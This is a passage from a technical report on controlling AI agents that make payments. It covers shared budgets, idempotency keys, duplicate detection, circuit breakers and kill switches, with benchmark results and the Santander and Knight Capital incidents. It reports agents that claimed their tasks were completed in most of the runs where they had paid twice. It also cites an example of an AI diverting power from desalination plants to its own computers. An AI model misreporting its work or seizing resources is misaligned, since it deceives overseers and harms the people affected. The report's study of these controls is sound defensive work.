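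Sharing one counter removes the copies but brings back the race condition. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, tested this with three sub-agents running at the same time on Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, and paying for their model calls from one budget. Each call cost 23 units, but the software had to estimate the cost in advance and put it at 31. Khan ran each arrangement 30 times.

| How the sub-agents shared the budget | Budget | Sub-agents that ran | Spent | Runs over budget |
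|---|---|---|---|---|
| One counter, no lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| One counter, with a lock and reservations | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Three equal shares | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Three equal shares | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

Without a lock, all three sub-agents checked the counter before any of them had recorded its spending. With a lock, the first sub-agent reserved 31 units of the 60-unit budget. A second reservation would have brought the total to 62, so the software refused the other two. Splitting the budget equally gave each sub-agent 20 units, too few for any of them to start. A second locked version, written in another programming language and with a shorter prompt, also never exceeded the budget.

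The 30 runs are closer to one run repeated than to 30 independent runs, because Khan set the model to give nearly the same output each time. Khan also set up the race deliberately by making the budget slightly smaller than the cost of the three calls, and the unlocked counter was safe with a budget of 69 units or more. Still, programmers do make this mistake, which appears in 11 entries of Khan's catalogue of overspending incidents.

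The locked counter was stricter than necessary. Two calls would have cost 46 units, well within the budget, but the estimates were so high that the counter allowed only one. A supplier payment has a known amount, so its reservation can be exact. A purchase whose final price may change needs a reservation for the highest price, and some of the limit will go unused until the seller settles the charge.

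Khan's main proposal is to have the compiler reject code that contains the mistake. Khan defined a budget in Rust that a program can split or hand over but cannot copy, and the compiler rejected all three attempts to write the unlocked version. A correctly locked counter gives the same result, but a programmer can forget the lock. The compiler's protection works only within one program, so it does not cover a budget shared by separate servers.

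When a budget is split among agents, *Agent Contracts* (2026) suggests equal shares if nobody knows how hard each part of the job is, or shares in proportion to difficulty if someone does. It holds back 10% to 15% for surprises and returns whatever a finished agent did not use to a common pool. If a $12,000 budget is split equally among three sub-agents with 10% held back, each gets $3,600. None of them can then pay a $3,800 invoice, even though nobody has spent anything. The $1,200 reserve can cover the difference if someone releases it.

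Giving each agent a share of the limit can work well when the job divides neatly. In Heng's study, giving one agent 14 commands and another 6 kept all five teams within the limit of 20. These teams also scored higher on the task than teams with one enforced counter, 0.96 against 0.87, but Heng had dropped a sign-off requirement from the runs with shares, so the scores are not strictly comparable.

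The alternative is to leave the budget undivided and charge each payment to every agent above the one that pays. Zhang does this with computing resources, and Wang combines it with shares. AESP takes a sub-agent's limit out of its parent's remaining budget and also charges the parent for everything the sub-agent spends. The whole group stays within the first agent's limit, even when sub-agents create more agents below them.

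A bug in the code that hands over an allowance can raise the limit. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a software library that subtracts the sub-agent's allowance from the parent's. An early version accepted negative amounts, so a parent with $4,000 left could have given a sub-agent minus $5,000 and ended up with $9,000. Sikaroudi fixed this in the next version. The parent must also wait until the sub-agent has no payments in progress before taking back an unused share, or the lost-reply problem returns.

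### Servers and banks that cannot communicate

A lock or a reservation needs one place that holds the total. Suppose a company with a $20,000 daily limit runs its payment software in New York and London, and the link between them fails when $4,000 of the limit is left. New York then receives a $4,000 invoice but cannot check whether London has already spent the money. If the rules let New York pay anyway, they also let London pay, and the total can reach $24,000. Zhu and Wang prove that this is unavoidable. To keep paying during an outage without risking the limit, each server must have received its own share of the limit before the outage, which no other server can spend.

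If each of two servers holds a $2,000 share of the limit when the link between them fails, each can keep making payments totaling up to $2,000. A $3,000 invoice has to wait, although $4,000 is unspent across the two. Moving unspent allowance from one server to the other also has to wait. If the limit were not split into shares, both servers would have to refuse every payment until the link was back.

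Splitting a small limit between servers can delay payments unnecessarily. If a company holds payments to one supplier once they total more than $5,000, and two servers each get $2,500 of that limit, an ordinary $3,000 bill has to wait for the servers to communicate, even on a quiet day. It is better to assign each supplier to one server, which keeps that supplier's whole total, and to split only the large limits.

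Databases can manage the shares automatically. In *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants*, Balegas, Serra and colleagues (2015) built a counter that servers holding copies of a database can use without contacting each other each time. They found it much faster than having the servers agree on every change. The servers can rebalance their shares whenever they are in contact. The sending server subtracts the amount first, and neither server may spend it until the receiving one accepts. If the message gets lost, that amount stays unavailable until the two servers establish whether the transfer happened.

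Zhu and Wang tested their version by exhaustively checking a simplified model of it and by crashing, at awkward moments, two programs that shared a budget. The limit held throughout. When they put back the rule that refunds a payment after a timeout, the tests detected the overspending. They did not test their version with live models or in a working business.

The same problem arises with two banks, which do not share a running total for a common customer. A company with accounts at both can enforce a $20,000 limit by setting limits of $12,000 at one and $8,000 at the other, without any contact between the banks. It can instead reserve every payment in its own ledger before instructing either bank, so that either account can use the whole limit. The ledger then has to be the only way to pay, because it would not include a $5,000 payment that an employee sent by hand through a bank's website.

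Some providers' limits are not exact. Stripe's *spending controls* says that Stripe adds up card spending on a "best-effort basis" and that the total may lag by up to 30 seconds. An agent that buys something every five seconds could make five or six more purchases before the total catches up. A business that needs an exact total has to reserve the amount of each purchase in its own ledger before the agent can use the card.

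## Detecting and preventing duplicate payments

An exact limit caps how much an agent pays, but it does not detect when two payments settle the same bill. If an agent pays a $3,800 invoice twice on a day with no other payments, the $7,600 total is well under a $20,000 limit, and neither payment needs approval.

A duplicate payment can occur when the software sends one request twice, usually because it got no reply the first time. It can also occur when two separate requests pay the same debt, as when a supplier emails an invoice and also uploads it to a portal, and a different agent handles each copy. A legitimate payment can look like either kind of duplicate. For example, a freight carrier that charges $2,400 a week sends weekly bills that differ only in date and number.

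### When a reply never arrives

Suppose an agent pays the $3,800 invoice and the connection fails at a bad moment:

1. The agent calls the payment tool, and the software sends the request to the bank.
2. The bank debits the account and pays the supplier.
3. The connection drops before the bank's reply arrives.
4. After 30 seconds the software stops waiting and reports a timeout to the agent.
5. The agent calls the tool again, and the bank treats the call as a new request and pays another $3,800.

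The agent wrongly treats a timeout as a failed payment. The same timeout can occur when the request never reached the bank, when the bank has already paid, or when the request is still on its way and the bank will pay later. The table shows how many payments the supplier receives in each case.

| What the agent does | Request never arrived | Bank has already paid | Bank will pay later |
|---|---|---|---|
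| Sends a new request | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Repeats the request with its original idempotency key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Does not send again | 0 | 1 | 1 |

*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) scores agents' decisions against these three situations. It treats a retry as justified only if a key guarantees that the retry has no second effect, or if there is proof that the original attempt ended without effect and cannot take effect later. A search that finds no payment does not prove this, because the payment may still be on its way.

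### How idempotency keys work

When a request carries an idempotency key, the bank stores the key with the outcome. If another request arrives with the same key, the bank returns the first request's status instead of paying again. At step 5 above, the bank would find the key and report that it had already sent the $3,800. The software should also attach the retry to the original reservation, or one payment will use $7,600 of the limit.

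An idempotency key works only for retries of an identical request. Stripe returns an error if a request reuses a key with different details, according to its *Idempotent requests*. In UK open banking, the bank must leave the original payment unchanged, and Open Banking's *Read-Write API Profile* allows it to treat the altered request as fraud.

Keys also expire. UK banks have to honor them for 24 hours, and Stripe may delete them after 24 hours. Modulr's *Error handling and duplicate prevention* and Lead Bank's *Idempotent Requests* both specify 48 hours, while TrueLayer's *Add idempotency to your payments requests* specifies 30 days. Suppose a payment times out at 4 p.m. on Friday, the agent asks a person what to do, and it retries with the original key when the person replies at 9 a.m. on Monday, 65 hours later. TrueLayer would still recognize the key, but Lead Bank would treat the retry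 as a new payment because the key had expired. The software should record when it first sent each request, and once the key has expired it should not resend until someone has confirmed with the bank that the first payment failed.

Stripe has customers generate their own idempotency keys and recommends random ones. When the customer uses an AI agent, the payment software should generate the keys without involving the language model. The software creates a record for the payment, saves a random key there before sending anything, and looks the key up for every retry. If the program crashes after sending, it finds the same key when it restarts.

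A key built from the agent's own words is less reliable. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes a program that computes a key by hashing the agent's name, the type of action, the contents of the request and the time period. Changing one character of a hash's input changes the result completely. The program computes the key once and reuses it for its own retry, which is safe. But if the agent makes a fresh call and the software computes the key again, the key can change. The agent may write "Invoice 2207" in the memo the first time and "Payment for invoice 2207" the second. With hourly periods, a payment at 10:59 and its retry at 11:00 get different keys. Two agents also get different keys if one takes over the other's work. The method can also block a legitimate payment, because two genuine $50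 payments to one contractor within the hour would share a key, and the bank would make only one of them.

*Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a business system that computes the key only from fields its designers chose for each tool. For supplier payments, good fields would be the invoice's record number in the accounting system and the installment number, because the agent doesn't generate either one.

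Showing keys to the model creates a further risk, because it may choose the wrong one. Liu and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna a timed-out request, its original key, an explicit guarantee that reusing that key was safe, and a second, invalid key. When the prompt labeled the invalid key "Candidate recovery key", Luna reused the correct key in only 10 of 40 decisions, used the invalid one in 11 and left the task unresolved in 19. When the label was "Alternative key string", Luna chose correctly in 39 of 40. Two other versions of GPT-5.6, Sol and Terra, were right every time. The tasks were software chores such as opening an issue, and the models ran with their reasoning turned off, so the figures are weak evidence of error rates in payments. Having software supply the key avoids the problem with any model.

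### Checking the ledger before paying again

If a payment system doesn't accept keys, the software can search the ledger for the first payment before sending another. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues tested a program that does this. After an unclear reply, it waits briefly and looks for the intended result. If it finds the result, it reports success. Otherwise, it sends the request once more.

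They ran Google's Gemini Flash-Lite on two simulated office tasks, activating a customer and recording an invoice. Neither task moved money, but both involved actions that should happen only once. There were 25 runs for each combination of task, fault level and method, 300 in all. At the highest fault level, requests had a 35% chance of timing out after being sent. The table shows the share of runs with a duplicate.

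| Task | Fault level | Retry without checking | Check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activate a customer | Low | 20% | 0% |
| Activate a customer | Medium | 44% | 16% |
| Activate a customer | High | 72% | 20% |
| Record an invoice | Low | 32% | 0% |
| Record an invoice | Medium | 52% | 16% |
| Record an invoice | High | 76% | 20% |

Checking clearly helps, but the comparison overstates how much, because the prompt for the unchecked agent told it to retry at once and leave out idempotency keys, which a well-designed system would not do. With only 25 runs each, two of the six differences could be due to chance. In a separate test on the customer task, agents that retried without checking produced duplicates in about 42% of runs, and agents that checked and then resent did so in about 28%. Agents that checked but never resent had the lowest rate, about 20%, and completed the most tasks.

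A ledger check cannot find a payment that has not been recorded yet. Suppose the software sends a payment request at 10:00:00 and stops waiting for a response at 10:00:30. It searches the ledger at 10:00:40, finds nothing, and pays again at 10:00:45. The original request goes through at 10:01:30, so the supplier is paid twice.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that checking the ledger before resending a payment request cannot guarantee that the supplier is paid exactly once. A lost request and a delayed one look the same in the ledger until the delayed one goes through. Any rule that always gets the supplier paid when a request is lost must resend it at some point, and the same rule will resend at the same point when the request is only delayed. If the delay is long enough, the supplier is paid twice. The software can avoid this if it knows the longest possible delay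 and waits that long before checking, but few providers publish that figure.

### Duplicates in 25,930 test runs

Li also measured how much duplication depends on the model, the software around it and the design of the tools. The test environment simulated six services, including billing, email and a database. A typical task was to charge two or three customers for an invoice and notify the finance team, and every task told the agent to do each action exactly once. The environment introduced a fault into one chosen action, then compared a record of everything that happened with what the task required. At first, only billing and one social media platform accepted idempotency keys.

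There were twelve types of fault. Four were timeouts, in which the action never happened, happened without a reply, happened 90 seconds later, or happened between 40 seconds and two hours later. Two were server errors, one of which appeared even though the action had gone through. In another, a batch stopped halfway, and in another, the network delivered a request twice and reported success. The last four were plain refusals, such as a temporary outage, and caused duplicates in only 0.4% of runs.

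The table shows how often each model made a duplicate payment in the basic setup. The first results column combines the lost reply, the misleading error and the half-finished batch, all of which an immediate check can settle.

| Model | A check can settle it | Action happens 90 seconds late | Network delivers twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 25% | 74% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0% | 46% | 74% |
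| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 65% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 68% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14% | 59% | 74% |
| Grok 4.7 | 11% | 72% | 75% |
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | 43% | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21% | 71% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 (87% of planned runs) | 83% | 84% | 85% |

The best models checked whether an action had happened before retrying it, which was enough when it had already happened but misled them when it was late. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before repeating a late action created a duplicate, mostly because they timed their wait from the error message. Better models can do little about double delivery, because no error appears and only a key sent in advance prevents the duplicate. Excluding double delivery, when the six strongest models took actions that accepted a key, only 1.5% of runs with a fault that could cause a duplicate ended in one. These rates cover emails,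 posts and tickets as well as charges.

Duplicates were more common when a tool offered an unreliable way to look up past actions than when it offered none. Without a lookup, the strongest models usually checked with a human operator, and 13% of runs produced a duplicate. With an unreliable lookup, they relied on it, and the rate was about 30%.

The program that runs the model had little effect on the duplicate rate. Three commercial agent programs (GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI) and a bare-bones program all produced duplicates in 26% to 30% of runs. Automatic retries mattered much more. Many software libraries resend a timed-out request without notifying the model, and when Li added this behavior, the share of runs that completed the task with no duplicate fell from 72% to 50%. A company that lets agents pay through such a library should turn off automatic retries for any payment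 without an idempotency key.

Changing the tools reduced duplicates most. In one test, Li let every tool that could create a duplicate accept a key. In a separate test, Li added a safety layer that attaches keys where it can, checks before resending and blocks repeats it cannot check. The table gives the share of runs with a duplicate, averaged over four models.

| Fault | Few tools accept keys | Few accept keys, safety layer on | All accept keys | All accept keys, safety layer on |
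|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply never arrives | 9% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Misleading error | 21% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Action happens late | 61% | 68% | 9% | 7% |
| Batch stops halfway | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Network delivers twice | 74% | 74% | 7% | 0% |

The safety layer did not reduce duplicates on late actions unless the tools accepted keys, and it raised GPT-6 Sol's duplicate rate on those actions from 50% to 71%. The model was told that the layer would check before any retry, and it then asked the human operator for help less often.

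When keys were available everywhere, 432 retries of late actions reused the original key, and none caused a duplicate. In another 56 retries, the first attempt had carried no key, and 68% of these caused duplicates. Two agents made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both created duplicates. This is good evidence for having the software assign one key to each payment and overwrite any key the model supplies.

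Waiting worked only when the delay was short and predictable. With a 90-second delay, agents that had to wait two minutes before checking avoided duplicates in 99% of runs. When delays ranged up to two hours, even a one-hour wait raised the success rate to only 84%, and the average task took 50 simulated minutes. Agents using keys with the safety layer reached 94% in a minute and a half.

Agents do not reliably report duplicates. In 90% of the 1,279 runs that produced one in the main experiment, the agent reported the task as completed. Removing the explicit instruction to act exactly once raised the duplicate rate from 12% to 22% on faults that a check could resolve, so the rates above may be too low for agents with ordinary instructions.

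### Two requests for one debt

Idempotency keys do not catch two separate requests to pay the same debt, because each request gets its own key. The software has to compare each payment with earlier ones. Suppose a company has paid its freight carrier $2,400 for invoice FC-0318, dated March 3. The table compares three rules on five later requests. The exact rule flags a payment with the same payee, amount, invoice date and invoice number. The loose rule flags one with the same payee and amount and a date within seven days. The third rule identifies the payee by bank account, ignores punctuation and leading zeros, and flags a payment if any three of the four details match.

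| Later request | Duplicate? | Exact rule | Loose rule | Three of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second copy of the same invoice | Yes | Flags | Flags | Flags |
| Same invoice, number entered as "FC 318" | Yes | Misses | Flags | Flags |
| Same invoice, carrier listed under a second name | Yes | Misses | Misses | Flags |
| Same invoice, amount misread as $2,040 | Yes | Misses | Misses | Flags |
| Next week's bill, FC-0325, dated March 10 | No | Allows | Flags | Allows |

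The third rule gets all five right, but it can fail too. If the carrier reissues the March 3 bill with a new number and date, only the payee and amount match, and the software pays twice. The rule would also flag agreed installments as duplicates, because they share a payee, an amount and an invoice number.

For installments, keeping a balance for each invoice works better. The software allows a payment only if it, plus the amounts already paid and reserved, does not exceed the invoice total. Ten payments of $4,500 on a $45,000 invoice all pass, and an eleventh fails because it would bring the total to $49,500. As with a daily limit, the software should check the balance and reserve the money in one step, so that two agents with copies of the same invoice cannot both pay it.

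### Most alerts are false when duplicates are rare

Suppose a company makes 10,000 payments a month, of which 10 are duplicates. Its matching rule flags 90% of duplicates and wrongly flags 2% of genuine payments. It therefore flags 9 duplicates and about 200 of the 9,990 genuine payments. Only 9 of the roughly 209 alerts, or about 4%, are real duplicates, although the rule classifies about 98% of payments correctly.

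In general, if a fraction *p* of payments are duplicates, and the rule flags a fraction *s* of duplicates and a fraction *f* of genuine payments, the share of alerts that are real is

*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Catching all ten duplicates instead of nine would hardly change the share of alerts that are real. Reducing false alarms would raise it, but for half the alerts to be real, the rule would have to flag fewer than one genuine payment in a thousand.

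The rule may still be worth having. At five minutes an alert, reviewing all 209 takes about 17 hours a month. If the average duplicate is $2,000, the reviews prevent $18,000 of mistaken payments a month, some of which the company would have recovered anyway. The larger risk is that a reviewer who sees 22 false alarms for every real one starts approving flagged payments without looking. An exact match on payee and invoice number produces few false alarms, so the software can hold those payments automatically. It can send weaker matches to a person, along with the earlier payment and both invoices.

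The same rule is far more accurate where duplicates are common. Suppose agents retry 60 payments after timeouts in a month, and in 20 cases the first payment had gone through. With the same error rates, the rule flags 18 duplicates and about one genuine payment. Software that records timeouts can safely hold every match that follows one. An agent that keeps repeating a payment also needs a circuit breaker.

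### Santander's duplicated payments

On December 25, 2021, Santander's UK bank paid out £130 million (about $175 million) a second time. The error involved 75,000 payments to people and companies that worked for or with 2,000 of the bank's business customers (Harty, 2021, *Santander accidentally sent people $175 million on Christmas Day*). The bank blamed a scheduling fault, and there is no suggestion that AI was involved.

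The average payment was about £1,700, too small to reach most approval thresholds. Every payee was genuine, so checking payees would not have caught the duplicates. A rule that compared each payment with recent ones should have matched nearly all of them. In the example above, about 2% of payments trigger an alert in a normal month. If almost every payment in a batch triggers one, the batch has probably run twice, and the software should hold the whole batch instead of sending a reviewer 75,000 alerts.

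Santander paid the duplicates from its own reserves, so its business customers lost nothing. To recover the money, it worked with the recipients' banks, including Barclays, HSBC and NatWest, and contacted recipients directly. Santander UK reported in its *Quarterly Management Statement* for the end of 2021 that the payments "have largely been recovered with non-material amounts outstanding". Neville (2022), in *Santander profits soar but fraud remains a problem*, reported the recovery on February 2, less than six weeks after the error. A "non-material" amount could still be a large sum for a bank that made £1.86 billion before tax that year. If 1% of the duplicates was still missing, that was £1.3 million.

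A smaller company should not expect to recover as much. Santander could approach other large banks about 75,000 payments with one obvious cause, and it could afford to cover the loss while it waited. A company whose agent pays a supplier twice has to ask that supplier for the money back, and if the payment went over an instant network, the supplier's bank may refuse to return the money.

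## Circuit breakers and kill switches for runaway agents

An agent stuck in a loop may pay the same invoice hundreds of times, and holding each duplicate for review would leave the agent running. A circuit breaker automatically halts the agent's payments once a measurement, such as the number of failed requests, passes a set level. A kill switch stops the agent entirely until a person restores it.

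A limit blocks any payment that would exceed it, while a circuit breaker reacts to something that has already happened, so some money has usually gone by the time it trips. Suppose an agent with no daily limit gets stuck in a loop and sends $4,900 payments as fast as its controls allow. A velocity cap of ten payments a minute blocks the eleventh but allows ten more the next minute, so 600 payments worth $2.94 million go out in an hour. A breaker that trips the first time the agent reaches ten payments in a minute lets out $49,000, and nothing more until the breaker is reset.

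### Closed, open and half-open

The vocabulary comes from electrical wiring, so "closed" means that payments flow and "open" means that they don't. Suppose a breaker trips when ten of an agent's last 20 payment requests have failed:

1. Closed. Payments go out, and the software records which ones fail.
2. Open. The tenth failure trips the breaker. The software now refuses every request without contacting the bank.
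3. Half-open. After 15 minutes the software lets one trial request through. If it succeeds, the breaker closes and the count starts again. If it fails, the breaker opens for another 15 minutes.

This cycle suits a bank system that has stopped answering. Waiting gives the system time to recover, and the trial shows whether it has.

The cycle works badly when the fault is in the agent. If an agent is paying every invoice three times, the trial payment will succeed because the bank has no reason to refuse it, and the breaker will let the agent continue. A timer can safely reset a breaker that tripped on bank errors. If it tripped on repeated payments, spending or losses, a person should look first and check any trial payment before it is made.

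### What can trip a breaker

The settings in this table are illustrations for an agent that pays suppliers.

| Trigger | Example setting | What it can miss | What can trip it wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated identical calls | Five payments of one amount to one payee in ten minutes | Repeats with slightly different details | Several weekly bills paid together |
| Error rate | Half of the last 20 requests failed | Wrong payments that the bank accepts | An outage at the bank |
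| Spending rate | More than $10,000 in five minutes | A slow leak | A month-end payment run |
| Rising cost per step | A model call costs over three times as much as the first | A loop of short, cheap steps | A long but genuine task |
| Realized loss | $2,000 that the company has failed to recover | Any loss the company doesn't know about yet | One large dispute with a supplier |

An error-rate breaker would not have stopped Santander's duplicated payments, because the payments went through. Using several triggers catches more faults but also causes more false alarms. Five triggers that each trip wrongly once in 100 working days would together halt the agent about once a month.

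### How much leaves before a halt

Let *v* be the average value of a payment and *r* the number of payments that go out per second. Let *t*<sub>d</sub> be the time from the start of the fault until something detects it, and *t*<sub>s</sub> the time from detection until payments stop. Let *F* be the value of payments in flight, meaning those already waiting in a queue that still go out after the stop. The company pays out

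*v* × *r* × (*t*<sub>d</sub> + *t*<sub>s</sub>) + *F*.

Suppose a faulty agent pays $4,900 every two seconds, always below the $5,000 approval threshold. An alarm sounds after 45 seconds, and blocking the agent takes another 15. By then it has made 30 payments, worth $147,000. If ten more are in the bank's queue and nobody can cancel them, the total is $196,000. A $20,000 daily limit would have stopped the agent in about eight seconds, after four payments worth $19,600.

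The breaker would have to detect the fault and stop the agent within those eight seconds to do as well as the limit. If it depends on a person who takes ten minutes to notice, the agent sends 300 payments worth $1.47 million.

Breakers are more useful where the limits have to be high, such as for a fleet of fifty agents allowed to send a total of $1 million a day. If a software update makes them all pay every invoice twice, a breaker that trips after the first few repeats can stop them with most of the $1 million unspent.

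A company can also reduce the loss by delaying payments. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes mandatory delays between an agent's decision and the resulting market action, to give people and other systems longer to respond. Suppose every payment waits 40 seconds in a queue that the kill switch can empty. When the switch takes effect at 60 seconds, only the ten payments from the first 20 seconds, worth $49,000, have gone out. With a 60-second wait, no payments would have gone out. An extra minute rarely matters for a supplier's invoice, but it would annoy a customer waiting for an instant transfer.

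### Breakers that wait for losses

In the simulated purchasing company, Mohammadi tested a breaker that halted all the agents once observed losses reached the company's $250,000 tolerance. When the breaker detected each loss immediately, total losses ended 3% (about $7,500) above the tolerance, because the purchase that tripped the breaker had already gone through.

When loss data reached the breaker 50 time steps late, losses ended at 2.2 times the tolerance, only slightly below the 2.4 times with per-purchase checks alone. The burst of purchases lasted 50 steps, so it ended before the breaker could react.

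When losses were detected instantly, the breaker had an advantage over the shared budget, which refused many purchases that would have fit within it. But a company usually learns what it lost on a purchase only when the supplier refuses a refund, perhaps weeks later, so a breaker triggered by realized losses should only back up faster triggers.

### Agents that run up their own bills

Public records of runaway agents mostly concern the cost of running them. Khan's June 2026 catalogue of 63 budget overruns covers what companies and developers paid to use language models, but not payments that agents made to other people.

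Khan searched the public issue trackers of 21 open-source projects for terms such as "runaway" and "infinite loop". Khan chose the projects partly because their trackers mentioned cost overruns or their software offered spending controls, and the catalogue leaves out closed commercial products and non-English reports. It therefore shows that overruns recur in independent projects, but not how often they happen. As a check, Khan looked at 20 projects chosen by popularity and found likely cases in 12, although only one person classified them.

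The 63 cases are part of a set of 110 reports that also includes missing features and requests for spending controls. Retry loops form the largest group, with 27 reports, but two reviewers agreed only moderately on which group each report belonged to. The largest single loss was about $2,150. Developers fixed several faults within two days of a report, but Khan found no case in which anyone prevented an overrun before a user had paid for it.

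Khan also ran an agent in a retry loop under several controls. Controls that capped the number of steps let costs reach almost 14 times the budget on one provider's model. Two controls that tracked spending checked it after each model call, so they let one call past the budget before refusing the next. That hardly matters when a call costs a few cents, but a breaker that works the same way on purchases lets through one purchase too many, which could cost $50,000.

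### Four breakers tested on rising costs

An agent usually keeps the replies it gets from tools in its history, and the company pays to process that history again at each step. A long reply from a faulty or hostile tool therefore makes every later step more expensive. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, tested four breakers that run outside the model and check the agent before each model call. At the middle of three settings, they stop the agent if any of these is true:

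- The input exceeds 20,000 tokens (the units of text that models process) in one step, or 50,000 in the session.
- The input grows by more than 10,000 tokens in one step, or by more than 2,000 tokens and three times the size of the first input.
- The agent uses tools in more than five steps in a row, or makes more than three tool calls in one step or 15 in total.
- The session's cost exceeds $0.10.

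The researchers replayed 41 recorded runaway sessions at each of the three settings, and the breakers stopped them all. The growth check tripped first in 40 of the 41. Without it, the other checks stopped five of the six types of session two to four steps later, after 4 to 15 times as much spending. The growth check tripped wrongly in 2 of 1,050 ordinary sessions. In seven further sequences built to test all four breakers, the most spent in any session was $0.105, because the cost breaker can block the next call but not the one that crossed the threshold.

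The cap on steps disrupted ordinary work much more, stopping all 60 genuine tasks of 8 to 12 steps at the sixth step. When Zhang and colleagues made the cap depend on whether the history was growing, it stopped none of these tasks, though the cost breaker still stopped seven.

They then tried raising the cost cap as the agent made progress. The cap started at $0.10 and could rise to $0.13 and then $0.16, but only after software, rather than the agent itself, had verified that the agent had completed set milestones. With a fixed $0.10 cap, the agent completed 13 of 24 tasks and the breaker interrupted nine. With the rising cap, it completed 22 with no interruptions, at an average cost of 11.3 cents instead of 9.9. The comparison used one model, Mistral Small 4. A payments team could do something similar by releasing the next part of a purchasing agent's limit when the warehouse confirms a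 delivery.

A breaker can also act on a forecast. *The Two-Ledger Model* (2026) describes a program that pauses a task when the estimated chance that its model bill will exceed the budget is above a set threshold. With the threshold at 50%, it caught 74% of the runaway tasks among 20,000 test transactions and paused 4.1% of those that would have stayed within budget. Raising the threshold to 90% cut these false pauses to 2.0%, but the program then reduced the 99th-percentile cost by 49% instead of 61%.

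### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On August 1, 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because a program that sent customers' orders to exchanges did not stop sending orders. This account comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

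Knight was installing new software on eight servers, and a technician missed one of them. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the signal that had once turned the function on. The function split a customer's order into many smaller ones. A counter was supposed to stop it when it had traded enough shares, but Knight had moved the counter to another part of the code in 2005 without retesting the function.

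That counter was a cumulative limit for each customer order, and Knight had unknowingly disconnected it seven years earlier. When 212 customer orders reached the eighth server, it sent millions of orders to the market. In 45 minutes the server made 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second, and Knight's eventual loss averaged about $10 million a minute.

Knight had several chances to catch the problem. Before trading began, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with an error message that named the old function, but they did not generally read such emails. Another part of Knight's software recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not send that information to the router. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. The main monitoring tool raised no alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading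 was heavy.

Senior staff noticed the unusual positions when the market opened, so most of the 45 minutes passed after the problem had been detected. Knight had no procedure for halting the router and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Its engineers tried to find the cause while the orders kept going out. They removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function on those too. A kill switch would have let them disconnect the router first and look for the cause afterwards.

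### What trading rules require

Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, the first enforcement action under the market access rule, according to the SEC (2013). The rule, 15c3-5, requires brokers to have controls that keep total orders within preset credit or capital thresholds, both for each customer and for the broker. According to SEC staff guidance, the controls must also reject orders that exceed set prices or sizes, individually or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates. For payments, the equivalents would be a cumulative limit, a velocity cap and duplicate detection. The controls must act before an order goes out, which Knight's monitoring tool could not do.

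*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires circuit breakers and kill switches more directly. Investment firms must count how many times an automated trading strategy has repeated. After a set number of repetitions, the system must disable itself until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The regulation does not provide for a half-open state or a timed restart.

Firms must also be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately, at every exchange they use. They must know which program, trader or client is responsible for each order, so that they can cancel one program's orders and leave the rest. They must review and test their shutdown arrangements every year.

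The regulation also requires alerts within five seconds of the event. For a payments agent, an alert's usefulness depends on how quickly someone responds. If the person who gets the alert takes five minutes to act, the agent that pays $4,900 every two seconds will have sent about $747,000 by then.

These rules cover securities trading, not payments, and the EU regulation does not mention AI. ESMA (2026), the EU's markets regulator, discusses AI in a briefing on algorithmic trading. According to the law firm Macfarlanes, the briefing is not binding, but ESMA expects firms' annual self-assessments to consider how AI affects their trading programs.

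### Payments already on their way

Stopping an agent does not recall the payments it has already sent. Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *TrustBound*, describe an agent that requests a $200 hotel payment and gets no reply. The company pauses the agent, but the payment may still be in the provider's queue and go through minutes later.

They separate three steps that a company needs to complete after a stop:

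1. Close admission. The payment software accepts and authorizes no new payments.
2. Discharge what remains. For each payment authorized earlier, the company establishes that it has completed or can never complete. A timeout or a request to cancel is not enough.
3. Reconcile. The company finds out the outcome of every payment on the list.

After the second step, no more money can leave, but the company may not yet know which payments went through. Nandi and colleagues prove that the three steps give a complete account if the software records each payment before authorizing it and no payment can take another route.

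They also tested working software against a simulated payment provider, using 864 combinations of event order and fault. The software settled 768 and correctly left 96 open. In another test, five scripted clients sent between 8 and 24 requests each, including invalid and repeated ones. Each client still caused exactly eight attempts to collect a payment. Neither test used a language model or a real payment provider.

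A kill switch for payments should cancel drafts, scheduled payments and anything in the company's own queue, then list the payments whose outcome is unknown and leave their reservations in place.

### Stopping part of a fleet

Stopping everything can itself cause harm. *The Law of Stop* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that diverts power from desalination plants to its own computers. If the agent is halted, the plants stay down and the population lacks most of its drinking water until capacity returns days later. In a bank, stopping every agent on payday because of a fault in supplier refunds could delay thousands of people's wages.

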